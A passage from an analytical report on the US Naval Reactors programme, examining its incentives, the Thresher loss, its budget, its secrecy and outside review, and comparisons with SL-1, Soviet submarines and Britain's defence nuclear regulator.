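To make up for this, the programme studies other people's accidents. Besides the *Challenger*, its training covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho that exploded in 1961 and killed three men. Trainees learn about failures that the programme has not had, although insiders still choose the cases and decide what lessons to draw.

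## One mission, one customer and a protected budget

Training enables people to judge a reactor, but whether they judge it honestly also depends on what their employer rewards. Naval Reactors has unusual incentives because it makes one kind of product for one customer.

In 2000 Bowman called the office a "single-purpose organization", but in the same testimony he gave it two aims, to provide "militarily effective" propulsion plants and to ensure that they operate safely and reliably. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program still states both aims, saying that it exists to give the country the most capable warships in the world and that its plants must be safe for the crew, the public and the environment. "Single mission" therefore means one product that must be both militarily effective and safe.

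As the Detroit permit showed, the Atomic Energy Commission could accept some doubt about one plant for the sake of a whole industry, whereas the director of Naval Reactors has no industry to promote. The office has never worked only on naval propulsion, since it also designed the Shippingport power station in the 1950s. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026), the present director told senators that the office was sharing its knowledge as the country turned back to nuclear power, but that naval propulsion came first.

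### Why the two aims usually agree

A submarine's crew lives next to the reactor and needs it to get home. NASA found that crews stay with their plants for two or three years, join a new ship years before its reactor first runs, and have a say in design. Much of what protects the core also helps the ship fight. A spare pump, for example, can prevent overheating and keep the ship moving after battle damage.

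The admirals who want the ship sooner are usually ashore, so they share less of the risk. The director shares some of it during trials. Rickover routinely led each new ship's first trials in person, and Houston led the trials of two submarines in 2025.

Foreign ports give the Navy another reason to avoid accidents. Its nuclear ships can visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, but only if the host government agrees. New Zealand has barred nuclear-powered ships by law since 1987, though none had an accident in its harbours. Bowman told the Senate that port visits were critical to American strategy and that the programme's environmental record made them possible. Even an admiral who cared only about military reach would want safe reactors. But the need for port access also gives the Navy a motive to keep quiet about small faults, since foreign governments can react only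 to what they know.

### When protecting the reactor endangered the ship

The two aims can conflict when a reactor scrams, or shuts down rapidly. The shutdown protects the core, but it may leave a submarine without the power to reach the surface. This probably happened to the *Thresher*, which sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963.

The court of inquiry, whose findings are in the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher Interim Release 8*, thought that a pipe two to five inches across had probably failed in the engine room and that an electrical fault had then shut down the reactor. It also thought that the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks had been too weak and had frozen up. At about 9:10 the ship reported a change of course and no trouble. At 9:11 the pumps that drive water through the reactor stopped or slowed. At 9:13 the crew reported "minor difficulties" and an attempt to blow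 the tanks, and at 9:18 the hull collapsed.

If the pumps stopped at 9:11, the reactor shut down automatically. The court concluded that in that case the crew could not have restored normal propulsion in the 7.1 minutes they had left. A battery-powered motor could have driven the ship at only about five knots. In the reconstruction the court preferred, the pumps slowed and the turbines drove the ship until at least 9:12 and a half. The court found that if the turbines had run much longer, the *Thresher* could have surfaced despite almost any broken pipe.

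The pumps' speed setting determined how easily an electrical fault could stop the reactor. At high speed the pumps needed so much power that only the steam-driven generators could supply it. At low speed the ship's battery could keep them running if the generators failed, and the reactor would not have scrammed. According to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, officers chose the high setting in 1961 so that the ship could accelerate quickly in an emergency, and Rickover was at the meeting and agreed. The extra speed turned out to help little in recovering from flooding. The submarine force did not receive advice to use the low setting on deep dives until after the *Thresher* sank.

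The procedure after a scram made the loss of power worse by requiring the crew to shut off steam to the engine room, which stopped both the main engines and the generators. The rule probably made sense for the reactor, because drawing steam from a plant that is producing little heat cools the water in the core. Colder, denser water makes it easier for the chain reaction to restart, and rapid cooling strains thick steel. But Rickover told the court that the plant's hot metal and water, together with the heat from decaying fission products, could make enough steam for a few minutes of propulsion, which could bring the ship to the surface.

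His office had already worked out how to do this. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, Rickover had authorised the emergency procedure for the *George Washington*, the first American submarine to carry ballistic missiles, but not for other nuclear submarines. In a third Institute article, a man who served aboard remembered the procedure as the captain's own standing order, which Rickover allowed although it broke his rules. Either way, Rickover knew that a crew might need steam after a scram, yet the *Thresher*, which could dive much deeper than earlier submarines, sailed under the ordinary rule. The Navy later approved the emergency procedure for all its nuclear submarines. No record released so far explains the delay.

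Naval Reactors was responsible for both the reactor's safety and the ship's propulsion, so it was well placed to balance the two, yet it left the cautious rule in force. A separate regulator responsible only for preventing reactor accidents would have had even less reason to let the crew use the steam. But anyone reviewing the rules with the ship's safety in mind might have asked why one submarine had an escape procedure and a deeper-diving one did not.

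The case against the shutdown rule does not depend on the burst pipe, the least certain part of the court's account. The court never saw the wreck, which searchers found and photographed a year later. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustics expert, said the underwater recordings lacked the sounds he would expect from major flooding. The Institute's second article suggests that smaller leaks and the squeezing of the hull made the ship only about 20,000 pounds too heavy, well under 1 per cent of its weight. If so, the shutdown matters more, because a little propulsion might have saved the ship.

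### Strict standards inside one compartment

The loss of the *Thresher* also shows how a single mission can leave nearby dangers for others to handle. In 1959 one of Rickover's officers found cracked welds in the hull of a submarine at the Mare Island shipyard. The hull was not Rickover's responsibility, but Duncan writes that he had workers take apart some of the reactor plant to inspect the surrounding hull, then replace every weld in that section. Elsewhere in the hull, the yard tested a sample of welds and repaired only the bad ones it found.

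The Navy treated the *Thresher*'s pipes in much the same way. Shipyards joined many seawater pipes by silver brazing, which seals the joint with a melted silver alloy, and several of these joints had failed on other submarines. Rickover had the joints welded instead in the reactor plant and in pipes passing through its compartment. The rest of the ship kept about 3,000 brazed joints of two inches or more. In 1962 the Bureau of Ships told the yard to test as many of the old joints as possible with a new ultrasonic method. The yard tested 145, on the condition that the work did not delay the ship, and 13.8 per cent failed. It then decided not to strip the insulation off other pipes to test more. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) estimates from the failure rate that more than 400 joints might have been substandard.

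Rickover sometimes used his authority to improve safety outside the reactor compartment. Before the *Thresher*'s first trials in 1961, one of his staff asked around the Bureau of Ships and found no special plans for the dive to maximum depth. The evening before the ship sailed, Rickover went to the yard and, against fierce opposition, demanded that it descend in steps of a hundred feet, with checks of pipes, valves and pumps at each step. He worked on the details until two in the morning. He led those trials because they were the first for the reactor. In 1963 he was not aboard, and the new captain planned a quick dive, with a more careful one to follow.

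Rickover's selectiveness may also have left the *Thresher* short of experienced officers. Vice Admiral William Smedberg, the Navy's head of personnel, told the court that Rickover had taken too few good officers from diesel submarines, though he respected Rickover's reasons. The *Thresher*'s captain and second-in-command had been aboard for three months and had never served in a deep-diving submarine of this kind. Choosing officers so strictly made the reactors safer, but it may have made the rest of the ship less safe. After the loss, the Navy set up a separate safety programme for flooding.

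### What the contracts reward

Naval Reactors sells nothing and has no competitor. A car maker that delays a model to fix a fault loses buyers to other companies, but the Navy cannot buy its reactors from anyone else. The office's two laboratories work only on naval reactors, so their managers cannot neglect a naval problem to win other business.

In 2003 the contractor that bought the large components had the same kind of cost-plus-fixed-fee contract as the laboratories. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory agrees to a fee of $500,000 for work expected to cost $10 million. If its engineers want another test costing $200,000, the government pays for the test and the fee stays the same. The laboratory's contractor gains nothing by skipping the test, and it gains little by saving money in general.

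Key component suppliers usually had fixed-price contracts. A company that had agreed to make the same equipment for $10.5 million would have to pay for the extra test out of its profit, so it would have a reason to leave the test out or argue that the specification didn't require it. This helps explain why the office directs inspectors at suppliers' plants instead of relying on the contract.

Long relationships give suppliers less reason to cut corners. Many of the 30 to 35 critical suppliers depended on the Navy for much of their business in 2003, so a supplier that cheated on one order could lose decades of later ones. But the office depends on its suppliers too. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says that heavy components take four to eight years to make, so a director who drops a poor supplier may wait years for a replacement, which weakens the threat to take business elsewhere.

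### The budget

The Department of Energy received $1.946 billion for Naval Reactors in the 2025 fiscal year and $2.134 billion in 2026. It requested $2.394 billion for 2027, an increase of 12 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) compares this with a rise of 35 per cent for nuclear weapons work and 1 per cent for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* plans another $10.09 billion for 2028 to 2031, or about $2.5 billion a year.

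These figures leave out the Navy's own spending on the reactor plants it installs in ships. They also slightly overstate what the office kept in 2026. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) reported that $96.74 million of that year's money had to go to another Energy Department office, which runs a reactor for testing materials.

No law guarantees the office's funding, which Congress votes on each year. Its budget is protected because it has a separate line, a four-star admiral to defend it, and a product the Navy cannot do without. Houston thanked Congress for its "historically strong support". A director with steady funding can order a costly repair without fearing that the laboratories will go unpaid. But having to ask for the money every year also gives the office a reason to protect its reputation.

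### Late submarines and bad welds

A steady budget does not remove deadlines. The *Columbia* class, the Navy's top purchasing priority, will replace missile submarines that are nearing the end of their service lives, and the Navy wants the first one on patrol in 2031. In an April 2024 review, the Navy estimated that this submarine would be 12 to 16 months late and that *Virginia*-class attack submarines were running up to three years late. The shipyards and their suppliers caused most of the delay, but delays put pressure on everyone who still has to approve a ship.

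Houston told senators in April 2026 that every reactor plant component for the first *Columbia*, including the core, would reach the shipyard in Connecticut that year. If so, the reactor should not delay the ship. The director will face a harder test when the plant is ready to start, because the yard and the Navy will want to recover lost time and only the director can authorise the start-up.

A mistake at that stage would be unusually expensive to correct. The *Columbia*'s core should last as long as the ship, more than 40 years. Bowman warned in 2000 that such cores remove the chance to examine reactor components halfway through a ship's life, and that a flawed one would have much worse consequences. The office also has fewer land-based prototypes to learn from, because it had shut down six of its eight by 2000. Bowman attributed the shutdowns to better computer models and a smaller need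 for operators.

The shortage of submarines has already affected the office's work. It recently refuelled two old attack submarines, the *Cheyenne* and the *Hampton*, to keep them in service. The programme had not refuelled a submarine of that class for nearly 15 years, and it used cores that had been in storage for decades. Houston presented this as proof of the staff's skill, which is fair.

In September 2024 the shipyard at Newport News, Virginia, one of two that build American nuclear ships, disclosed that some welders had not followed required procedures. The Navy Secretary told Congress that the problem affected 26 ships. Three were already in service, including the submarine *Hyman G. Rickover*, and the Navy judged them safe to operate. It did not announce any fault in a reactor plant, but the reactor and the rest of the ship come from the same yard, under the same pressure to deliver.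 Houston's 2026 statement does not mention the welds or the late submarines.

### What the Navy pays

The items in Bowman's testimony add up to a request of about $678 million from the Energy Department's budget for 2001. The 2027 request is three and a half times as large. Prices have not quite doubled since 2001, so spending has nearly doubled in real terms, while the number of reactors has fallen from 103 to 97. The office is now paying for new buildings as well as new reactors, so the increase is not necessarily a sign of waste.

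Some of the office's costs result from spending less in the past. Only $17.3 million of Bowman's request, under 3 per cent, was for construction. Many of the office's main buildings date from the late 1940s, and the Idaho facility that handles and examines used fuel is more than 60 years old. Houston said that without the ability to examine used cores, the Navy might have to restrict how it operates its ships when problems arise. He also put the cost of cleaning up old sites and buildings at about $7 billion.

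Naval Reactors has made technical progress without rivals. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and present ones last more than a million. But all of these gains came within the family of water-cooled reactors that Rickover chose in the 1950s. Admiral Mumma's worry from that time still applies, because the Navy has no second programme to compare with this one.

Congress also struggles to know what a reactor should cost when there is one buyer and often one possible supplier. The office's largest construction project is a new facility for used fuel in Idaho. Houston said independent reviews of its cost and schedule would help check the office's planning assumptions, but the office itself commissioned those reviews.

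## Secrecy and outside review

Outside review matters more for reactor safety than for building costs, and Naval Reactors often chooses its own reviewers for safety too. Secrecy makes the effect of this choice hard to judge, partly because people use the word to mean several things. The office classifies its designs, settles technical questions in private, and answers to no outside body that could forbid it to run a reactor.

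Secret designs, private decisions and the lack of an outside veto can each exist without the others. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews the nuclear weapons plants and holds public meetings about them, even though their work is highly secret. An inspector with a security clearance can read a classified design without having the power to reject it. A state official who has never seen a reactor drawing can still cite a laboratory for polluting groundwater. The need to keep submarine designs from rival navies therefore does not, by itself, justify making decisions in private or having no outside veto.

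### What is secret

The secrecy rules cover far more than drawings. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described them after a long inquiry at Naval Reactors' laboratories (GAO 1991). Some documents are "confidential restricted data", which only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see. Others are marked NOFORN, which bars their release to foreign governments without Naval Reactors' approval and also keeps them from the American public.

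A wider category, "naval nuclear propulsion information", covers the design, operation, administration, maintenance and repair of the plants, and related training. Publishing this information is illegal even when it is unclassified. Most of the office's technical requirements fall into this category, so an independent engineer cannot compare them with the rules for civilian reactors.

The office's deputy director told GAO that secrecy protected the Navy's technical lead and limited the spread of nuclear technology. He also cited access to foreign ports, which depends on assurances that American ships follow the same safe practices abroad as at home. This last reason is weaker, because secrecy doesn't make the assurances true and it stops host governments from checking them.

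### What the office publishes

The office has reported every year since 1966 on the radioactivity its ships release. It also publishes annual reports on radiation doses and workplace safety, and sends copies to other agencies. In a covering letter to Kristine Svinicki, who chaired the NRC from 2017 to 2021, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program credited its safety to "critical self-assessment" and "strong, centralized oversight". The program used the letter to inform the regulator of results and did not ask it to approve anything.

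The harbour reports are the most useful for accountability because other people can test them. Anyone with a boat and a good detector can look for cobalt-60 in the mud near a submarine pier. In 2025 the Navy analysed about 1,300 sediment samples from eleven harbour areas and detected no cobalt-60, according to Mueller and colleagues. They add that states' own monitoring has given consistent results. Surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also agreed with the Navy, but the latest reports date from 2005. An Energy Department laboratory checks samples from each harbour at least once a year, but this is a check on technique rather than outside review, because Naval Reactors is part of that department.

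Even these reports give yearly discharges near shore only as less than a fixed ceiling, so readers cannot tell whether they rose or fell from year to year. Rickover quoted the same ceiling to Congress in 1979. Mueller and colleagues also repeat his comparison that a person who drank everything released into any one harbour in a year would stay within a nuclear worker's annual dose limit.

The bigger gap is that the annual reports do not list the faults that crews report, the dissents that engineers write or near misses. They deal mainly with what escapes from a plant and whom it reaches.

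### How secrecy might help

Privacy probably makes people more willing to report small faults, because managers would have a reason to write fewer reports if each one reached the local newspaper. By July 1990 the office's nine land-based prototype reactors had produced more than 12,000 incident reports over 247 reactor-years, or nearly one a week for each reactor. In one incident, a student removed the wrong fuses and caused an emergency shutdown. In another, a worker entered the reactor space without one of his two radiation meters, although the other showed no exposure.

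Staff also have a reason to report bad news quickly. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003), Storm Kauffman, the office's head of reactor safety, said that people in parallel reporting lines competed to be the first to tell headquarters about a problem. An engineer who expected the news to become a public scandal might be less keen to report it first.

Secrecy may also have helped the office keep its political support. Rickover said in 1979 that Congress, mainly through its committees on atomic energy, the armed services and spending, had fully supported him for more than thirty years, while the Navy and the Defense Department had not. Congress's support would have been harder to keep if every fault had set off a public campaign. But this effect is hard to separate from that of the Navy's need for submarines, which would have led many members of Congress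 to support the office anyway.

Civilian experience weakens the argument about frankness. The NRC sends both civilian plants and the naval laboratories notices about pumps, circuit breakers and other parts that have proved unreliable. Between January 1988 and August 1990 the Bettis laboratory checked 360 of these notices and found 30 that applied to its own reactors. Civilian plants were therefore reporting enough faults, under a much more open system, for the Navy to learn from them. The secrecy rules make it hard for the Navy to share its own lessons with civilian plants.

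### How organisations lose their near misses

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, gives reasons to distrust a clean safety record that only the organisation itself can check. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used declassified files and interviews to study the US military's command of nuclear weapons, which, like Naval Reactors, had avoided disaster. He found many more close calls than its reputation suggested.

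On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. Someone from the command post drove towards the runway, flashing his lights to stop them.

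Sagan argued that organisations learn poorly from such events because the people involved expect blame. Operators have a reason to leave their mistakes out of reports, and commanders who must answer for those mistakes have a reason to play down the ones they do report. Leaders then see a record that is better than the real one and conclude that the safeguards work, while secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting it.

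This argument only slightly weakens the Navy's claim that it has never had a reactor accident. A melted core would be hard to hide, because hundreds of people would have to treat the crew, tow the ship and replace the reactor. The argument matters more for near misses, because data on them are private and could help show how low the true accident rate is, which the accident count cannot do.

The separate letters to the director give Naval Reactors some protection against the problem Sagan describes, but the director has the most to lose if the record looks worse. Sailors have also sometimes hidden their failures from the whole system for weeks or years, as with the forged logs on the *Hampton* and the cheating at Charleston.

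Secrecy also delayed outside criticism after the *Thresher* sank. The Navy began releasing much of the evidence from its inquiry only in 2020, after James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for it. Until then, people outside the programme had little chance to question the reactor shutdown procedure in detail.

### The audit of 1991

Outsiders can check for hidden near misses by reading the private files, as GAO did at the laboratories. In August 1989 Representative Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee on energy and the environment, asked for an investigation. He had heard allegations, mainly about the Knolls laboratory, of radiation overexposure, unsafe reactor design and careless handling of asbestos and waste. He was also concerned that the office had historically received little outside oversight.

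GAO's staff worked from January 1990 to February 1991. They invited more than 4,000 Knolls workers to contact them outside working hours at an office in Albany. They read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports, including every one since the start of 1988 and all those since 1983 that Naval Reactors had ranked as more significant. They also checked the exposure records of 153 workers, took 57 air samples to look for asbestos, and followed the paperwork for 78 waste shipments. A nuclear engineer reviewed the reactor designs.

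They found no basis for the claims that conditions were unsafe. In 247 reactor-years no prototype had suffered an accident that damaged its fuel, a stricter test than the Navy's own definition of a reactor accident. But those years were only about 7 per cent of the programme's total at the time, judging from the figures Rickover gave in 1979, and none were at sea.

The auditors did find faults. In 1986, sailors removing asbestos at a Knolls training site worked for three months in air that exceeded federal limits. Naval Reactors sent five of its own people to investigate, and they blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. GAO also examined sixteen radiation incidents at Bettis. In five of them, Naval Reactors had already found that the first estimates of workers' doses might be too low and had raised them.

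GAO also looked for signs that the office was using secrecy to avoid embarrassment. From thousands of classified documents, its staff picked 11 that they thought should not have been classified. The office's classifiers agreed about six and lowered the restrictions on two more. One concerned a crane that had rolled ten feet in high winds, and another an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. But unclassified documents discussed asbestos, chemical spills and contamination. GAO concluded that the office was overcautious rather than deceptive, but that its secrecy had fed public suspicion, especially around Knolls.

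These auditors rarely praised the Energy Department. In testimony that April, GAO (1991) said it had reported on the department's problems many times and welcomed the chance to discuss "a positive program in DOE". GAO's staff also had full access to the files, and the invitation to employees let witnesses bypass their managers.

The audit still had limits. The auditors did not draw a random sample of classified documents, and the programme's own people had written the incident reports. The audit team had one nuclear engineer, while Naval Reactors employed about 300 engineers to review designs and design changes. The audit covered the laboratories and training reactors, not the ships or shipyards, where most of the risk lies.

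Insiders had taken complaints to Congress's auditors before. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations from two former instructors at the training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, including leaking valves and frequent unplanned shutdowns. A later review, summarised by the policy site Legis1, covered a different subject, the cost of cleaning up the office's old sites. The 1991 audit is 35 years old, and most of the people it examined must have retired.

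### Who can say no

The table lists the outside bodies that might check Naval Reactors and what each can do.

| Body | What it reviews | Its power |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | New designs and major changes, when the office asks | Advice |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reactor safety, when the office asks | Advice |
| Congress | The budget, the law and complaints | Can withhold money, change the law or request an audit |
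| GAO | Whatever Congress asks it to examine | Can read files and report |
| EPA and state agencies | Air, water and waste at sites on land | Can inspect and cite violations; permits set binding limits |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Nothing at the laboratories, which adopt its asbestos standards by choice | None |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nothing, because Congress excluded the office | None |
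| Foreign governments | Visits by nuclear ships | Can refuse entry |

Rickover told Congress in 1979 that the NRC and its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, "independently reviewed" the safety of his ships. They did, but GAO found that the law exempted his office from their oversight and that they reviewed the ships at the office's request. The Navy's practice of obtaining the NRC's agreement before running a new reactor, which ERDA described in 1976, was therefore a custom rather than a legal requirement.

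Under this custom, the NRC objected that one prototype might release too much radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered changes to the plant. Another prototype, in Idaho, failed a standard siting test, which assumes that 15 per cent of the fission products escape. Under that assumption, the dose at the site's edge would have exceeded the limit. The NRC accepted the reactor anyway because hardly anyone lived nearby and the emergency plans were good enough. A licensing body might have accepted it too, but it would also have had the power to refuse.

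In 2003, NASA found that the NRC was still reviewing new naval designs. The expert panel's scope has since narrowed. The law gives it an "independent advisory role", according to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), but Executive Order 14300 required it to cut its work to the minimum necessary, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Committee Narrows Focus for December Meeting Sessions* (2025). At a 2026 NRC meeting, a speaker praised the panel for concentrating on "unique, new, and novel" technologies. Neither source mentions naval plants. The *Columbia* class's new core would seem to qualify for review, but changes to older plants may not.

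Congress has the most power, since it can cut off the money or take the combined mandate away. At the 2003 meeting, Thomas Beckett, then the office's deputy director, stressed that the office was totally accountable to the President and Congress. But the committees that know the office best have also long supported it. The 1991 audit came from a subcommittee of a different committee, Government Operations, whose job was to investigate federal agencies rather than fund submarines.

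Environmental agencies have legal authority only over the office's pollution, not its reactor designs. The EPA and New York State enforce the conditions of a permit covering boilers and other sources of air pollution at the Knolls site, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Environmental Reports and Permits*. New York's inspectors visited the Knolls sites 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990, sometimes without warning, and found nothing reportable. Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation to Bettis in July 1990 because chemicals from old waste dumps had polluted the groundwater.

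The safety board's exclusion matters less than it may seem, because the board can only make recommendations, although the Energy Secretary has to answer them publicly. The office sends it annual reports anyway. In September 2003 the board's chairman, Conway (2003), wrote to Bowman that the programme was a model and that its personal accountability for safety was "worthy of emulation". His praise has limited value as outside review because it drew on the office's own reports and on NASA's study, which the office had helped to write. Kauffman also noted a week later that past and present board members and staff had come from the programme.

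### Is a combined mandate an unchecked one?

Naval Reactors both builds reactors and regulates their safety, but outsiders check some of its work. They have read its files, led it to change a reactor and cited one of its laboratories for pollution. On reactor safety, though, the director can go ahead despite the NRC's objections, so NRC review works as a check only if the director keeps asking for advice and is willing to be persuaded by it.

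Advice is harder to ignore when it is public. The AEC's experts could not stop the Detroit permit either, but once their doubts were public, the commissioners had to defend the decision openly. Naval reviewers work with classified designs, so the public might never learn that a director had overruled them. Secret designs and a purely advisory regulator are each defensible, but together they remove much of the political pressure to heed a warning. The NRC could restore some of that pressure, without revealing anything about the design, by stating each year whether it had any unresolved objection to a naval reactor.

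## Other reactor programmes and other ways of dividing the roles

The main features of Naval Reactors have all been present since its early years, so separating their effects means looking at programmes that had only some of them. If a programme that both built reactors and regulated their safety had accidents, that combined mandate is not enough to prevent them. A combined mandate is also not the only way to achieve a record like that of Naval Reactors if a programme with a separate regulator did just as well.

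### The Army's reactor in Idaho

In the 1950s the US Army wanted small reactors to heat and power remote bases. The AEC developed them with the Army and judged their safety, much as it did for the Navy. The two programmes shared a parent agency, a military customer and a narrow purpose, but they differed in who understood the reactors and who was accountable for them.

One of the Army's prototypes, SL-1, stood at the same Idaho test site as the Navy's. On 3 January 1961, after a holiday shutdown, three servicemen were reassembling the drives that move its control rods when the reactor exploded and killed them.

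The investigators whose findings the Atomic Energy Commission (1961) sent to Congress could not be certain what caused the explosion. They suspected the central control rod, which the crew had to lift by hand during the job. The rod would have had to rise more than about 20 inches, almost as fast as a person could move it. This might have happened if it had stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard.

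The design was such that withdrawing one rod could start a runaway chain reaction. As an exercise, Naval Reactors has its new engineers design a reactor that stays shut down with one rod stuck out, a requirement that rules out this failure.

SL-1 had also been deteriorating. Strips of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so holds back the chain reaction, were bending and coming away from the fuel. Control rods had stuck so often that the staff thought of the sticking as an old problem with the seals. A formal study of the missing boron recommended that the operators stop their routine inspections of the fuel and keep the reactor running. The investigators concluded that a prudent operator would have shut the reactor down.

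It is hard to say whose job that was. A contractor, Combustion Engineering, ran the plant with an Army crew who knew the routine work but had little training in reactor physics. The AEC's Idaho office supervised the contractor, a headquarters division supervised the Idaho office, and another division checked that the supervision happened. The AEC's licensing staff and its panel of outside experts had reviewed the original design, but nobody had to consult them again unless the Idaho office thought a change was significant. In late 1960 the office refused to let the contractor raise the reactor's power from 3 megawatts to 8.5, but allowed 4.7, which it decided was not a significant change.

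The AEC both developed and regulated SL-1, so combining the two roles does not by itself prevent accidents. SL-1 lacked a single person, like Rickover, with both the knowledge to see the danger and the authority to stop the reactor. Curtis Nelson, who chaired the investigation, thought that clearer responsibility might have prevented the explosion, but so might routine audits by people independent of the operators. Naval Reactors has clear responsibility, and its field representatives provide some of the independent auditing.

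The AEC acted on both lessons. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024), Commissioner Robert Wilson told Congress that no future reactor would be able to start up from the movement of a single rod, and that independent groups should periodically appraise every reactor. Some reactors at the Idaho site stayed shut for two years while committees expanded two-page procedures into thick books.

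The Army later tested a reactor that fitted on a trailer and was cooled by nitrogen gas. Leaks and failed welds interrupted its operation, and it ran for only 664 hours in all before engineers found that temperatures above 1,200°F had corroded its steel pipes. Only a few years earlier, Rickover had been opposing a gas-cooled reactor for surface ships. The Army's experience suggests that his insistence on familiar materials mattered, though it does not prove him right about ships.

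### Soviet submarines

The Soviet navy is a closer match. It had a large fleet of nuclear submarines, most of them with pressurized-water reactors, and ran them in secret, for a single military purpose, without a separate regulator. If those features were enough to explain the American safety record, the Soviet record should look similar.

Ølgaard counted sixteen reactor accidents on Soviet and Russian vessels in about 7,700 reactor-years up to 1994, or one for every 480. He found none in about 4,100 Western reactor-years, 3,600 of them American. The Soviet and Russian fleet had about 65 per cent of the combined reactor-years. If both groups had been equally risky per reactor-year, the chance of all sixteen accidents falling in that fleet would have been 0.65 to the power of 16, or about one in 900. Counting only the eight severe accidents raises the chance to about 3 per cent.

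The count may understate Western accidents, and Ølgaard warned that the US Navy might have been better at avoiding publicity. But he could check the Soviet reports against physical evidence. He matched accidents on his list to most of the damaged reactors that the Soviet navy had sunk near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and to the submarines with ruined cores that were still waiting for disposal.

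Nine of the sixteen accidents involved a loss of cooling. Four of these happened in reactors cooled by liquid metal, which can freeze in the pipes. Naval Reactors had given up liquid metal after the *Seawolf*. The other five happened on first-generation submarines and an icebreaker, the *Lenin*, which had weak emergency cooling. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant in the North Atlantic, and crew members went into the reactor compartment to build a makeshift cooling line. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

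Another five were the runaway chain reactions that happened during shutdowns, as at SL-1. Two occurred during refuelling, two during work on the control rods and one during a pressure test. Ølgaard blamed human error and missing instruments. These accidents are the strongest evidence for Naval Reactors' practice of controlling work most tightly just before a reactor starts, because they happened during maintenance rather than operation at sea.

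Poor discipline affected operations too. In June 1989 a submarine's reactor lost coolant near Bear Island, between Norway and Svalbard, and the crew cooled the reactor with water from outside the ship. By one account, a sailor closed the supply line and forgot to reopen it before he went to dinner. By the time an alarm alerted the crew, the fuel was probably already damaged.

Secrecy did not make the Soviet navy safer, and it may have kept crews from learning about each other's accidents. The secrecy continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Aleksandr Nikitin, a retired naval officer, spent almost a year in custody for helping to write a report on the Northern Fleet's nuclear hazards. His employer, the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2003), says a court found he had used only open sources, and that he won his final acquittal in 2000. When Bellona asked the defence minister to declassify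 information about the accidents, the head of the navy replied that he knew of no open sources on them.

The Soviet and American programmes differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. Soviet designers were hurrying to catch up with the Americans, most of their submarines had two reactors, and several ministries and design bureaus shared the work. But the comparison does show that being military, secret and devoted to one product is not enough to explain the American record, and neither is freedom from an outside regulator.

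### Britain's regulator without legal powers

Britain's first nuclear submarine, the *Dreadnought*, had an American reactor, and Rolls-Royce developed later British reactors from the same type. The British and American navies therefore have similar reactors and similar secrets, but they divide the responsibilities differently.

Rolls-Royce, a private company, is the technical authority for the British reactors, and the Ministry of Defence pays for them. A separate team in the ministry, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, oversees the reactors' safety. It grants an authorisation that its *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment DNSR Quarterly Report* (2026) describes as "akin to licensing" under civilian law. Its inspectors visited Vulcan, the navy's reactor test site in northern Scotland, three times between April and June 2026 and took no enforcement action.

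The defence regulator's role is only partly like licensing. Fingleton (2025) explains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a review for the Prime Minister, that it has no direct legal powers because its authority comes from ministry policy. The defence regulator can raise concerns, make recommendations and take a dispute to the ministry's leaders. The civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation can order a plant to shut down and can prosecute its operator. It also licenses some defence sites, so one dockyard may answer to both regulators.

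A regulator that can only escalate depends on senior people acting on what it tells them. The regulator's parent body, the Defence Safety Authority, publishes a yearly judgement of safety across the armed forces. In the latest, the *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), it complained that the committee of senior officials responsible for safety had taken little visible collective action on the previous year's report. It also called the shortage of qualified people the most persistent obstacle to improvement, though it reported progress on submarines. The union Prospect's *Time to stop talking and start acting* calls the nuclear regulator under-resourced and mentions 95 posts that had been empty for two years. Prospect represents the staff and was arguing for better pay.

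The British also have a secrecy problem. In January 2012 instruments at Vulcan detected a small amount of radioactivity in the test reactor's cooling water, a sign of a tiny breach in the metal around the fuel. Although the ministry running the programme had its own regulator, the government did not tell Parliament until March 2014, when it announced that it would refuel one of its missile submarines as a precaution.

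Britain has had no known reactor accident at sea, but this is weak evidence of how good its regulator is. Ølgaard put the British and French fleets together at about 500 reactor-years by 1994. An accident-free record of that length is consistent with a rate as high as one accident per 170 reactor-years.

Fingleton complained about cost and delay, not accidents. He found that up to six regulators could oversee one defence project with none of them in the lead. The ministry and the regulator were also rechecking the details of Rolls-Royce's analysis because they gave too little weight to the company's own controls. At Naval Reactors the government's engineers do this analysis themselves or direct it, so they have less reason to repeat it. But a separate regulator exists to provide second and third checks, and some of what Fingleton calls duplication may be worth the cost and delay.

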